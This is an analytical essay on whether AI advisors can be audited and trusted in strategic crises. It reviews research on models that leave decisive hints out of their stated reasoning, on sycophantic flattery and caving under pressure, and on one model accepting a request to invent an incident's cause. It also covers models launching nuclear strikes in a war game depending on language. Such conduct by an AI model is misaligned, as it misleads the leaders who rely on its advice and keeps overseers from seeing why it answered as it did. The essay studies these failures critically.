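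Leaders may also ask an advisor to predict how someone else will behave, as Trump reportedly did about the Venezuelans. This depends on the advisor's skill at playing other people, and the early results are poor. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated members also rarely disagreed with one another, even when instructed to. Newer models may do better, but a leader can't infer that from how well they answer questions about treaties.

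None of the four tests involved people receiving advice, so they cannot show whether a leader would over-trust a model on strategy. Testing that would take an experiment in which people first use an AI advisor on questions they can check, then decide how far to follow its advice in a crisis where they can't check it.

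## Can anyone check how the advice was reached?

War games record which option a language model chose, but a leader deciding whether to follow its advice also needs to know what the choice depended on. With an earlier model, anyone who has the formula and inputs can work this out.

In a made-up index that warns of an attack, analysts score three signs from 0 (normal) to 1 (what they would expect just before a war), multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The alarm sounds if the total reaches 0.65.

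| Sign | Weight | Reading | Contribution | The alarm stops if this reading alone falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops near the border | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Civil defence drills | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Hostile broadcasts | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The score is 0.70, so the alarm sounds. If an attaché who knows the border region points out that many of the troops are there for a yearly exercise, the analysts might lower the first reading from 0.8 to 0.6. The score would then fall to 0.60 and the alarm would stop. The alarm depends on one judgement that anyone can see and dispute.

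The last column of the table shows a simple sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. Changing inputs together can reveal effects that changing them one at a time misses. Lowering the first reading to 0.75 or the second to 0.3 leaves the alarm on, but doing both lowers the score to 0.645 and turns it off. A critic can challenge the weights in the same way. If the first two signs swapped weights, the same readings would give 0.62 and no alarm.

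This kind of check cannot show whether the three signs predict war. It also requires access to the formula, which outsiders never had for RYAN and its 40,000 weighted elements. Real models are far larger than the toy index, and outside checks of two of them show how much work an audit can take.

### An epidemic simulation

In March 2020 the British government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, to decide how to respond to Covid-19. CovidSim simulates individual people in households, schools, universities and workplaces and calculates who infects whom. Its forecasts helped move policy from herd immunity, in which the virus spreads until enough people are immune, towards suppressing the virus. The version that produced those forecasts was closed-source, so outsiders could not read its code at the time.

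Researchers from several European institutions later ran that version and reproduced the published results exactly, but only on one cloud-computing service. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed. Reproducing a forecast does not show that it was sound, so they also did a sensitivity analysis on a newer, public version.

CovidSim has 940 inputs. With advice from the Imperial team, researchers picked 60 to test and narrowed those to the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the program about 3,000 times on a supercomputer for each of two scenarios, varying the 19 inputs together within plausible ranges. Relative to their averages, the forecasts were two to three times as uncertain as the inputs.

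For one scenario, the Imperial team had projected 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and a total five or six times as high was unlikely but possible. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolated. An adviser who knew this in March 2020 could have told ministers to focus on those three estimates when questioning the projection.

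The analysis appeared in February 2021, eleven months after the decision. It is a stronger criticism of the forecasts' precision than of the policy. The Imperial team never claimed to predict the exact number of deaths. They mainly argued that the government would have to combine several measures, and they also showed that doing nothing would be disastrous. Evidence that the published totals were probably too low would, if anything, have strengthened the case for suppression.

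### An energy forecast

The second audit, which was less friendly, examined a study of the world's energy supply over the next half-century. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, began the study after the 1973 oil shock. The work took seven years, involved more than 140 scientists and cost about $6.5 million. In 1981 the institute published two detailed scenarios and drew "robust" conclusions from them. One conclusion implied that the world had to build a nuclear power plant every few days for 50 years.

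Bill Keepin came to the institute that year to study the models, and what he found troubled him so much that he dropped his original project to investigate. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he showed that the models' outputs were nearly identical to their inputs. He could reproduce the main results with simple arithmetic from the researchers' assumptions, some of which their own study called "guesstimates".

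The supply model was also extremely sensitive to small changes in cost, because it always chose the cheapest available energy source within its limits. In the scenario for Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, electricity from ordinary nuclear reactors cost $136 per kilowatt-year until 2005, when the cheap uranium ran out and the price rose to $146. Electricity from fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, cost $143. From then on, the model added breeders as fast as its limits allowed, because of a 2% cost difference that nobody could predict 25 years ahead. In Latin America, breeders would have disappeared from one scenario if the researchers had classed 8.7% of the uranium as cheap instead of 1.6%.

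Keepin also tested the scenario for the United States and Canada. When he raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal mining by what he called 7%, nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero.

The modellers Häfele and Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They put Keepin's changes into the real model, which took about five minutes, and nuclear power remained in the results. They also found that his 7% was a total over the whole period. His change raised the coal limit by almost 40% by 2030, which is not minor. And they argued that he had misunderstood the exercise, which was meant to keep a large set of assumptions consistent with one another, not to predict the future.

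But their own figures support much of his case. With the 16% and a true 7%, nuclear output in 2030 fell by two-thirds, to about a quarter of all electricity. With the higher coal limit, it fell to about 3%. Keepin had overstated his result, but a modest change in costs still changed the scenario greatly. Early tests at the institute had shown similar problems in a prototype, and the final report did not cite those tests.

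This dispute shows what an explicit model allows. The two sides disagreed bitterly about nuclear power, but each could rerun the other's calculations, and they narrowed one part of the dispute to whether a coal limit had risen by 7% or 40%. The checking was also slow. Keepin's critique, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), appeared two years after the study, and an earlier critic had not had access to the detailed documentation. A journal published the critique alongside an article by Brian Wynne on how policy analysts mix informal judgement with formal calculation. Both became widely known, according to Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*.

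Only people with access, skill and time could therefore audit earlier models. Even if a government has the access and skill, a leader in a crisis usually lacks the time. The IIASA study also shows that people may trust a model more because it looks hard to audit. Keepin thought the project's size lent authority to its conclusions.

### Why reading the weights does not help

A language model also consists of numbers, called weights, and some developers publish them. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model with 685 billion weights. An epidemiologist can look at CovidSim's figure for the delay before sick people isolate and say that it is too low, but access to a language model's weights doesn't allow the same kind of audit, because no weight stands for something like the chance that an adversary is bluffing. Training adjusts all the weights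 together, so the same weight may contribute to answers about blockades, recipes and tax law.

The training data is not a list of assumptions either, because it probably includes conflicting arguments about whether blockades work. Ordinary training keeps no record of which passages shaped a given answer, so even a complete copy of the data would not show why the model gave that answer.

Some researchers try to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this work is too complex for people without advanced expertise to use. Most people who want to know why an AI advisor recommended a blockade will ask it instead.

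### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* points out that ministers and senior officials usually question how their staff reached a conclusion, to check its quality and bring out the trade-offs. An official who submits a language model's draft without such questioning may pass on political assumptions that the minister does not share. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior Australian public servants for *The future of Generative AI in policy work* and heard a similar worry that publicly available AI tools can be "black boxes", making it hard for a government to be transparent.

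An AI advisor will readily give reasons for its advice, but they are useful for an audit only if they are faithful, meaning that they state the factors that produced the answer. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and Herrewijnen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a language model's explanations are faithful. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, by predicting text, and that process gives it no access to its own workings.

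To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers first ask it a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as someone's opinion, a mark next to the option or what looks like a leaked answer key. If the model switches to that option, the hint was very probably the reason, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

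In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers. How often models acknowledged them ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models least often acknowledged hints that suggested an answer they had supposedly given before (35.5%) and hints that gave someone's opinion (53.9%). A leader who mentions what the generals think, or who returns to a question the next day, gives the model the same kind of hint.

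A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the texts that reasoning models write before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. A leader who reads only the answer would usually miss the acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, examines this gap. It also cites research that probed models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early, then kept writing as if they were still working it out.

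These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the 2025 figure for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because older and newer AI judges can classify the same reasoning very differently. They also tested 30 models, including the main commercial models of 2026. Recent Claude models followed wrong hints less often than those of 2025, but every model still followed some. All 30 were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right.

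Such tests are harder to repeat on the newest commercial models because many developers now show users only a summary of the working text. A government that wanted to audit its AI advisor's reasoning would depend on the developer for the full text.

As evidence on the other side, Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. This is the company's judgement of its own product. It also doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, because reasoning can be a good guide to a model's next action and still leave out something that influenced that action.

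A model's stated reasoning is worth reading even if it sometimes leaves out what decided the answer. If a hint decides half of a model's answers and the model mentions the hint in 40% of those cases, then out of 100 answers, 20 mention the hint, 30 were decided by it but don't mention it, and 50 were not decided by it. When an answer doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint decided it is therefore 30 in 80, or about 38%, down from 50%. If the model mentions the hint in 90% of the cases where it decides the answer, the chance falls to 5 in 55, or 9%. So the lack of any mention of a cause is fairly good evidence that it didn't decide the answer with the most faithful of Young's models, and weak evidence with the least faithful.

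### How good reasons can hide the cause

Suppose a minister asks an AI advisor whether to seize a suspicious ship and mentions that the navy's top admiral is in favour. The advisor recommends seizing it and gives three reasons, based on maritime law, an earlier case and the small risk of retaliation. The minister's staff check all three and find them correct. Yet if the minister had left out the admiral's opinion, the advisor would have recommended waiting and given three correct reasons for that.

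Checking the reasons cannot reveal that the admiral's view tipped the balance, because nothing in them is false; they only leave this out. In the toy index, the admiral's view could have affected the score only by changing a reading or a weight, and a critic could have found that change.

An earlier model's documentation can also misdescribe how people reached its results. IIASA's widely published diagram showed its models feeding results back to one another until the results agreed. Keepin found that part of this loop existed only "in theory", and that analysts had made many of the adjustments in their heads. Häfele and Rogner replied that they had never claimed the loop was formally closed, and that they considered such judgement a virtue. Still, Keepin found the contradiction in the study's own technical report, and he found cost reductions for coal power in the computer's input files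 that the documentation did not mention. Someone who doubts a language model's description of its reasoning has no such files to check.

### The same crisis in different words

A critic can still test a language model the way the attaché tested the toy index, by changing something and seeing whether the result changes. But the model's answer may change even when nothing important has changed.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise a president in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. Each model answered the same question in free text 20 times per simulation. A program compared the replies in pairs and scored their difference from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produces a score of about 0.08, and changing a text's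 meaning produces a score of about 0.37. All five models' replies varied from run to run by more than synonyms or rearranged sentences could explain, and some pairs recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common.

Much of this variation comes from the random choice of each fragment of text, which the operator can turn off. When the researchers turned it off and reworded the question without changing its meaning, the rewording could alter most models' advice more than the randomness had. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but newer models' advice still varies. When Jensen and colleagues asked newer models each crisis question five times, at least four of a model's five answers agreed on only 67% of the questions.

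Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences to some scenarios, one saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and the other mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear threats or use more often. The change may be reasonable, because a threat to national survival is relevant information, but it means that whoever drafts the question can influence the advice, as the officers who filled in RYAN's reports could influence its warnings.

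Sound advice should not depend on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. In a version where the model's side was certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

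Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, again using the version in which a launch was unnecessary. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet launched.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 93% | 37% |
| Question in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. The top-left figure may be the most striking for an auditor. Just telling the model to do all its analysis in English more than doubled its launch rate in English runs, which was 40% without that instruction.

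In English, the model typically wrote that launching removed all uncertainty with no downside. In Japanese, it often weighed the moral harm of killing millions, which was not part of the question. Each explanation is coherent, and neither would lead a reader to suspect that the model gives the opposite advice in the other language.

The experiment is limited because each percentage comes from 30 runs of an artificial game, the models were set to reason only briefly, and another Claude model translated the questions. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. An auditor who checked only for consistency would have preferred these five because their results hardly changed between languages, but that consistency was not a sign of better judgement.

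### What a critic can still check

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, not as a report of how the model reached its answer, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its origin. They add, however, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are only partly compatible, because a reader can test an argument's claims without knowing where it came from but can't test a consideration that the model left out.

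Sources are the easiest thing to check. Staff can find out whether a cited treaty exists and contains the clause in question. This catches invented facts, but it doesn't show that the treaty influenced the recommendation.

Staff can test advice better when the advisor states its premises. Suppose an AI advisor recommends a blockade because the adversary has fuel for only 30 days. Staff can ask the intelligence service whether the figure is right. They can also tell the advisor that the adversary has fuel for 300 days and ask again. If it recommends the blockade nine times out of ten with the first figure and twice out of ten with the second, the fuel figure affects the advice. If it still recommends the blockade eight times out of ten with the second figure, the stated reason had little effect. Staff need to run each version several times because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a change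 as small as a missing comma can alter an answer.

Repeated runs are also the easiest way to discover that an advisor's recommendation varies. If a model recommends a blockade in 60% of runs, a leader who asks once will see a confident case for one side. Asking five times will almost always reveal the split, because the chance that five independent runs all agree is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. If the model recommends the blockade in 90% of runs, all five will agree about 59% of the time. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, not that its advice is good. The models in Touchent's game that nearly always launched were very consistent.

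The most thorough option is to ask the AI advisor to write an explicit model, such as a small index or simulation, and to base the recommendation on its result. Young describes a research technique in which the language model translates a question into a computer program and running the program produces the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of that step by construction. Critics can then quickly change a reading or a weight, as with the toy index. Häfele and Rogner's five-minute rerun required the institute's own software and specialists, but an AI advisor can write and rerun a small model while the leader's staff are still discussing it.

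This brings back the old problems along with the old advantages. The language model may have chosen weights that match a conclusion it had already reached, just as IIASA's researchers produced 50-year projections that were little more than their own assumptions in numerical form. Young also notes that the technique does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program. And somebody still has to decide whether the adversary's resolve is 0.3 or 0.8 before an index can combine it with other readings.

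A complete check is possible in mathematics. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then tests whether each step follows logically from the earlier ones. If every step passes, the theorem is true. It hardly matters whether anyone understands how the AI found the proof, or whether the AI's account of the process is faithful, because the proof contains everything that makes the theorem true. People need to check only that the formal statement means what they intended.

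Some parts of strategic advice can be checked. Staff can recalculate how long a fleet needs to reach a port, and a lawyer can look up the rules on searching neutral ships. But no program can test whether closing the port will make the adversary back down. The only direct test is to close the port, and even that would show just one adversary's response on one occasion.

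## Do AI advisors tell users what they want to hear, and does it change decisions?

An AI advisor's advice on closing a port may depend partly on whether the leader asking already wants to close it. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users and to agree with or argue for their existing views. Language models are often sycophantic, but researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether this makes people's decisions worse.

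### Why training rewards agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that people prefer, and people often like to hear that they are right. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since a model that assumes the user is right seems more helpful.

Sycophancy should be worst on questions that very few raters can answer, such as whether a blockade would work. Suppose raters compare a correct reply that contradicts the user with a wrong reply that agrees. Those who know the answer pick the correct reply, and the others pick the agreeable one 70% of the time. If 60% of raters know the answer, the agreeable reply wins 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the comparisons. If 20% know it, the agreeable reply wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and training pushes the model towards agreement.

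The best-known public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that was keeping sycophancy under control.

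### Forms of sycophancy

Flattery is praise for the user or the plan, such as calling a draft ultimatum brilliant. It is the easiest form of sycophancy to notice, and a reader can delete it without losing any information.

An AI can also agree with a false claim. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites an experiment in which models did far worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446. A minister who wrongly believes a treaty has expired might get advice based on that mistake.

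Selective argument is harder to catch because every sentence may be true. For example, an AI advisor might give four good reasons for the blockade a leader favours and one against it, when an even-handed advisor would have found three of each.

Finally, a model may abandon a sound answer when a user pressures it without offering new evidence. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested four models on a measure in dementia care that involved deceiving the patient. The researchers worded the question in five ways, with varying social pressure to approve, and scored the replies from 0 to 7 for how well they covered points such as risks of deception and honest alternatives. From the mildest wording to the strongest, Mistral Large's average fell from 6.0 to 0.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6, GPT-5's from 7.0 to 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2. The decline was sudden.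 All four still scored at least 5.0 at the second-strongest level, so a test using only moderate pressure would have made them look fairly robust.

### How current models score

A model's sycophancy score depends heavily on the test. Older tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a wrong statement or abandon a correct answer, and recent models now rarely fail them. In a small trial in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three recent models gave sycophantic replies to such questions at most 6.7% of the time, and usually 0%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy, not that sycophancy has disappeared.

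Models are more sycophantic in longer conversations. *FIGS* (September 2026) tested eight current models in 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy. Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26.2% of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64.4%. Five of the eight failed in about half or more.

The test also included 110 conversations in which the user deserved support, to catch models that are needlessly cold. Grok, the least sycophantic model, failed 26.4% of these, while Gemini failed only 5.5%, so Grok's low sycophancy did not simply reflect better judgment about when to agree. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight colder. Gemini's failure rate on these conversations rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. An advisor that always objects is no more useful than one that always approves, because its answer doesn't depend on the plan.

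A newer model can be more sycophantic than the one it replaces. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was small, but a government whose supplier replaces the model every few months can't assume that its advisor will stay as candid.

### What an echo costs

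In the earlier example, the advisor is right 90% of the time and the user 60%. Suppose the advisor is now sycophantic and repeats the user's view on half of all questions, but answers independently on the other half. It is then right 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75% of the time. A user who always follows it does better than alone (60%) but worse than with an advisor that always answers independently (90%).

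Sycophancy also makes an advisor's agreement weaker evidence that the leader is right. The leader and the honest advisor agree on 58 of 100 questions and are right on 54 of those (93%). With the sycophantic advisor, they agree on 79 and are right on 57 (72%). A leader who treats the sycophantic advisor's agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

The sycophantic advisor contradicts the leader on 21 questions and is right on 18 of them (86%), the same share as before. The leader therefore has good reason to listen when an advisor that usually agrees raises an objection.

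This example simplifies sycophancy, since a model more often slants its arguments toward the user's view than repeats that view outright. But the example still shows that the same advisor can look helpful or harmful depending on what researchers compare it with.

### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026; preprint October 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgements. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time, a difference of 48 points. These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which a typical model did for 885 of the 3,027 requests.

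The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, again counting only clear replies. They sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A single human adviser would sometimes have disagreed with the forum too. Cheng and colleagues also say in the preprint that the human answers to the general requests came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend or an aide.

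The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In one experiment, those who read the endorsement felt 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to make amends. In the other, the figures were 43% and 21%.

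In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do. People who talked to it felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

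Participants rated the sycophantic replies that misled them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source 6% to 9% more on some measures, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Telling them that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but neither that label nor a cold, machine-like tone weakened its effect on their judgement. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, in the experiment that measured this. Participants often called sycophantic models "fair" or "honest". Leaders who have learned to discount flattery from people may therefore fail to discount it from an AI.

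People can also fail to notice sycophancy. Bo and her co-authors asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot went along with the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The students followed more bad advice with the agreeable chatbot and got worse results. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The experiment is better evidence that users don't notice sycophancy than of how much harm it does, because the researchers built the agreeable chatbot to detect and support misconceptions, and an ordinary model would probably do less harm.

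### Advice about choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to give a stranger, how much tax a household owed, or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

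The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, was sycophantic. In the average conversation, 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with participants more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

The researchers measured the chatbot's effect by the gap between people who initially leaned towards a high number and those who leaned towards a low one. The gap would have grown if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. It was 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone, and 0.22 standard deviations (about a fifth) smaller among those who talked to the chatbot. The high and low leaners had each moved about 0.1 standard deviations towards the other group.

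The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. It grew by more than chance would easily explain in only one task, in which people were asked how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect was about the same for moral and non-moral decisions, and for decisions with and without a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 economists, psychologists, computer scientists and others, 82.3% of whom predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

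For some decisions, however, participants talked to a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, which was also told to help them feel confident in their leaning. It gave supporting points 77% of the time, and the gap stayed almost as wide as it was without any AI, whereas the ordinary chatbot had narrowed it. The share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's influence on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. Deleting compliments from an AI's answers would therefore do little to protect a leader from this influence.

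Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap because its answers still included points people had overlooked. Someone leaning towards a choice has usually already thought of the reasons for it, so the chatbot's few opposing points can influence them more than its many supporting ones.

Moving away from a first instinct can make a decision worse, because the instinct may be right. On the tasks with a correct answer, though, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who decided alone, so the advice helped on average. The other tasks had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the new choices were better.

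Both chatbots made people more confident in their decisions. The more sycophantic one raised confidence more, even though it seemed to reduce errors less. The difference in errors was not always statistically clear, but if it is real, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence more than its help justified, which is the kind of effect that leads to over-trust.

These results did not come from an unusually honest chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and about two thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. All 54 still gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The researchers found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024.

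### How both results can hold

The two teams asked different questions, although both used sycophantic chatbots.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the advice | A quarrel with another person | Money, forecasts, sharing, policy and games |
| What the sycophantic AI competed with | An AI that criticised the user | No AI at all |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | The final choice, often with money at stake |
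| Which users | People in a dispute, in two experiments on the side a crowd had judged wrong | People leaning either way |
| Result | People held more firmly to their own side | Opposing sides moved closer together |

The choice of comparison probably matters most. In the example of the echoing advisor, Cheng and colleagues would correctly find harm because they would compare 75% with 90%, while Conlon and Schwardmann would correctly find a benefit because they would compare 75% with 60%.

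Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Judging by the figures for the live conversations, people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and about 4.2 after talking to the critical one. Nobody knows how they would have rated themselves without any chat. If that rating was 4.5, the sycophantic chatbot made them more self-righteous, but if it was 5.5, both chatbots made them less so, the sycophantic one slightly and the critical one much more.

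The harm from sycophancy may also depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that it could do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved. Someone describing a quarrel has a reputation to defend, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number. An international crisis includes both kinds of question. Estimating how long an adversary's fuel will last is like estimating the tax bill. Judging whether one's own government provoked the adversary, and should now offer a concession, is closer to the quarrel, and a sycophantic advisor that makes people less willing to apologise could be dangerous there.

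The studies' findings also seem to conflict on what users like. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People may like some agreement but not too much. If so, companies have little reason to make their models more sycophantic than they are now, or as critical as the chatbot that got 75% of people to admit fault.

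One consistent finding is that more sycophantic chatbots leave people closer to their initial positions, whether compared with critical chatbots or mildly sycophantic ones. An ordinary AI advisor may still be an improvement for a leader who would otherwise decide alone, but it may be worse for one who would otherwise have heard frank criticism.

### Advising managers

Researchers have also tested whether models will contradict a boss. These tests are closer to an advisor's work than the quarrels and games are, but they measure only what the model writes, not what a manager does with it.

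Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models business problems that contained a bad instruction from management. One instruction defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Another was to move half the company's customers from bottles to tubes without losing any bottle sales. A third was to invent the cause of an incident so a report could go out on time.

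Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to all three flawed scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 accepted the target of 100 users but refused to invent a cause. Gemini also rejected the impossible sales order, while GPT-5.1 noted the problem and then tried to work around it. DeepSeek 3.2 accepted all three. The test can't rank the models reliably because it has only one scenario for each kind of flaw, but it does suggest that models object more readily to an obvious lie than to a foolish goal. Foolish goals are probably the more common problem in strategy.

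In the same study, researchers wrote 30 business problems with vague or contradictory instructions, then had experts clear up the ambiguities. An AI judge scored Gemini's advice for both versions from 1 to 5. The score for respecting the limits in the problem rose from 3.15 to 4.53 after the ambiguities were cleared up, but the score for practicality hardly changed. A leader who gives vague instructions may therefore get a plan that looks practical but isn't what they wanted.

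A model can also err in the opposite direction. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of money already spent on it. The model advised a fictional vice president who had put $10 million into one division of a company and now had another $20 million to invest. In 500 runs where the division had continued to decline and the vice president wanted to reinvest in it, the model never supported the plan.

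This may not show independence, because the model supported reinvestment only 5.6% of the time in another 500 runs where the division was recovering and reinvestment was far more reasonable. The vice president's attachment to the division, rather than the division's results, may have led the model to oppose reinvestment. The scenario also comes from a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, and the model's training data may have included it. In the remaining 1,000 runs, the vice president proposed switching divisions, but the paper describes the scoring of these runs inconsistently, so they don't show which explanation is right.

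The same model behaved differently when its role came with a personal stake. Barkett and colleagues told it to play an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. This isn't sycophancy, because the model was playing the executive rather than advising one. But it shows how far the framing of a decision can change the answer, and leaders often describe a crisis in terms of what they have already committed to it.

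### Powerful users and long relationships

None of these experiments involved a user with real power. The participants were mostly members of the American public and a few students, and the only senior decision-makers the models advised were fictional. Powerful people could be harder to sway because they are used to advisers with agendas, or easier to sway if they are used to agreement or if the model defers to their title. No study here measured whether a model defers more to a head of government than to an ordinary user.

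Participants also used the AI only briefly. Cheng's live conversations lasted eight rounds. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants completed ten tasks in about an hour, and the chatbot's effect on them did not change noticeably between the first five and the last five. It is mildly reassuring that the chatbot drew people who used AI at least once a week away from their first leaning more than it drew others. But a leader may consult the same advisor for years, on related questions, and come to value it because they feel it understands how they think.

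The stakes were also low. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks offered a bonus of a few dollars, and nobody in Cheng's experiments had to send the letter of apology. High stakes might make people look harder for objections, or make them more eager for reassurance.

A more relevant experiment could put former ministers and officers through a crisis exercise lasting several weeks. The organisers would record which option each person favoured before every decision, then assign them at random to an ordinary AI advisor, a more critical one or none. The group without AI would avoid the gap in Cheng's design, and the critical advisor would supply the comparison missing from Conlon and Schwardmann's. The exercise still could not reproduce the fear of losing a real war or election.

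## How do agreeable AI advisors compare with courtiers and groupthink?

A leader who doesn't consult an AI in a crisis will usually consult people, and people can be agreeable too. So whether a sycophantic AI makes the leader's decisions worse depends partly on how candid those people would have been.

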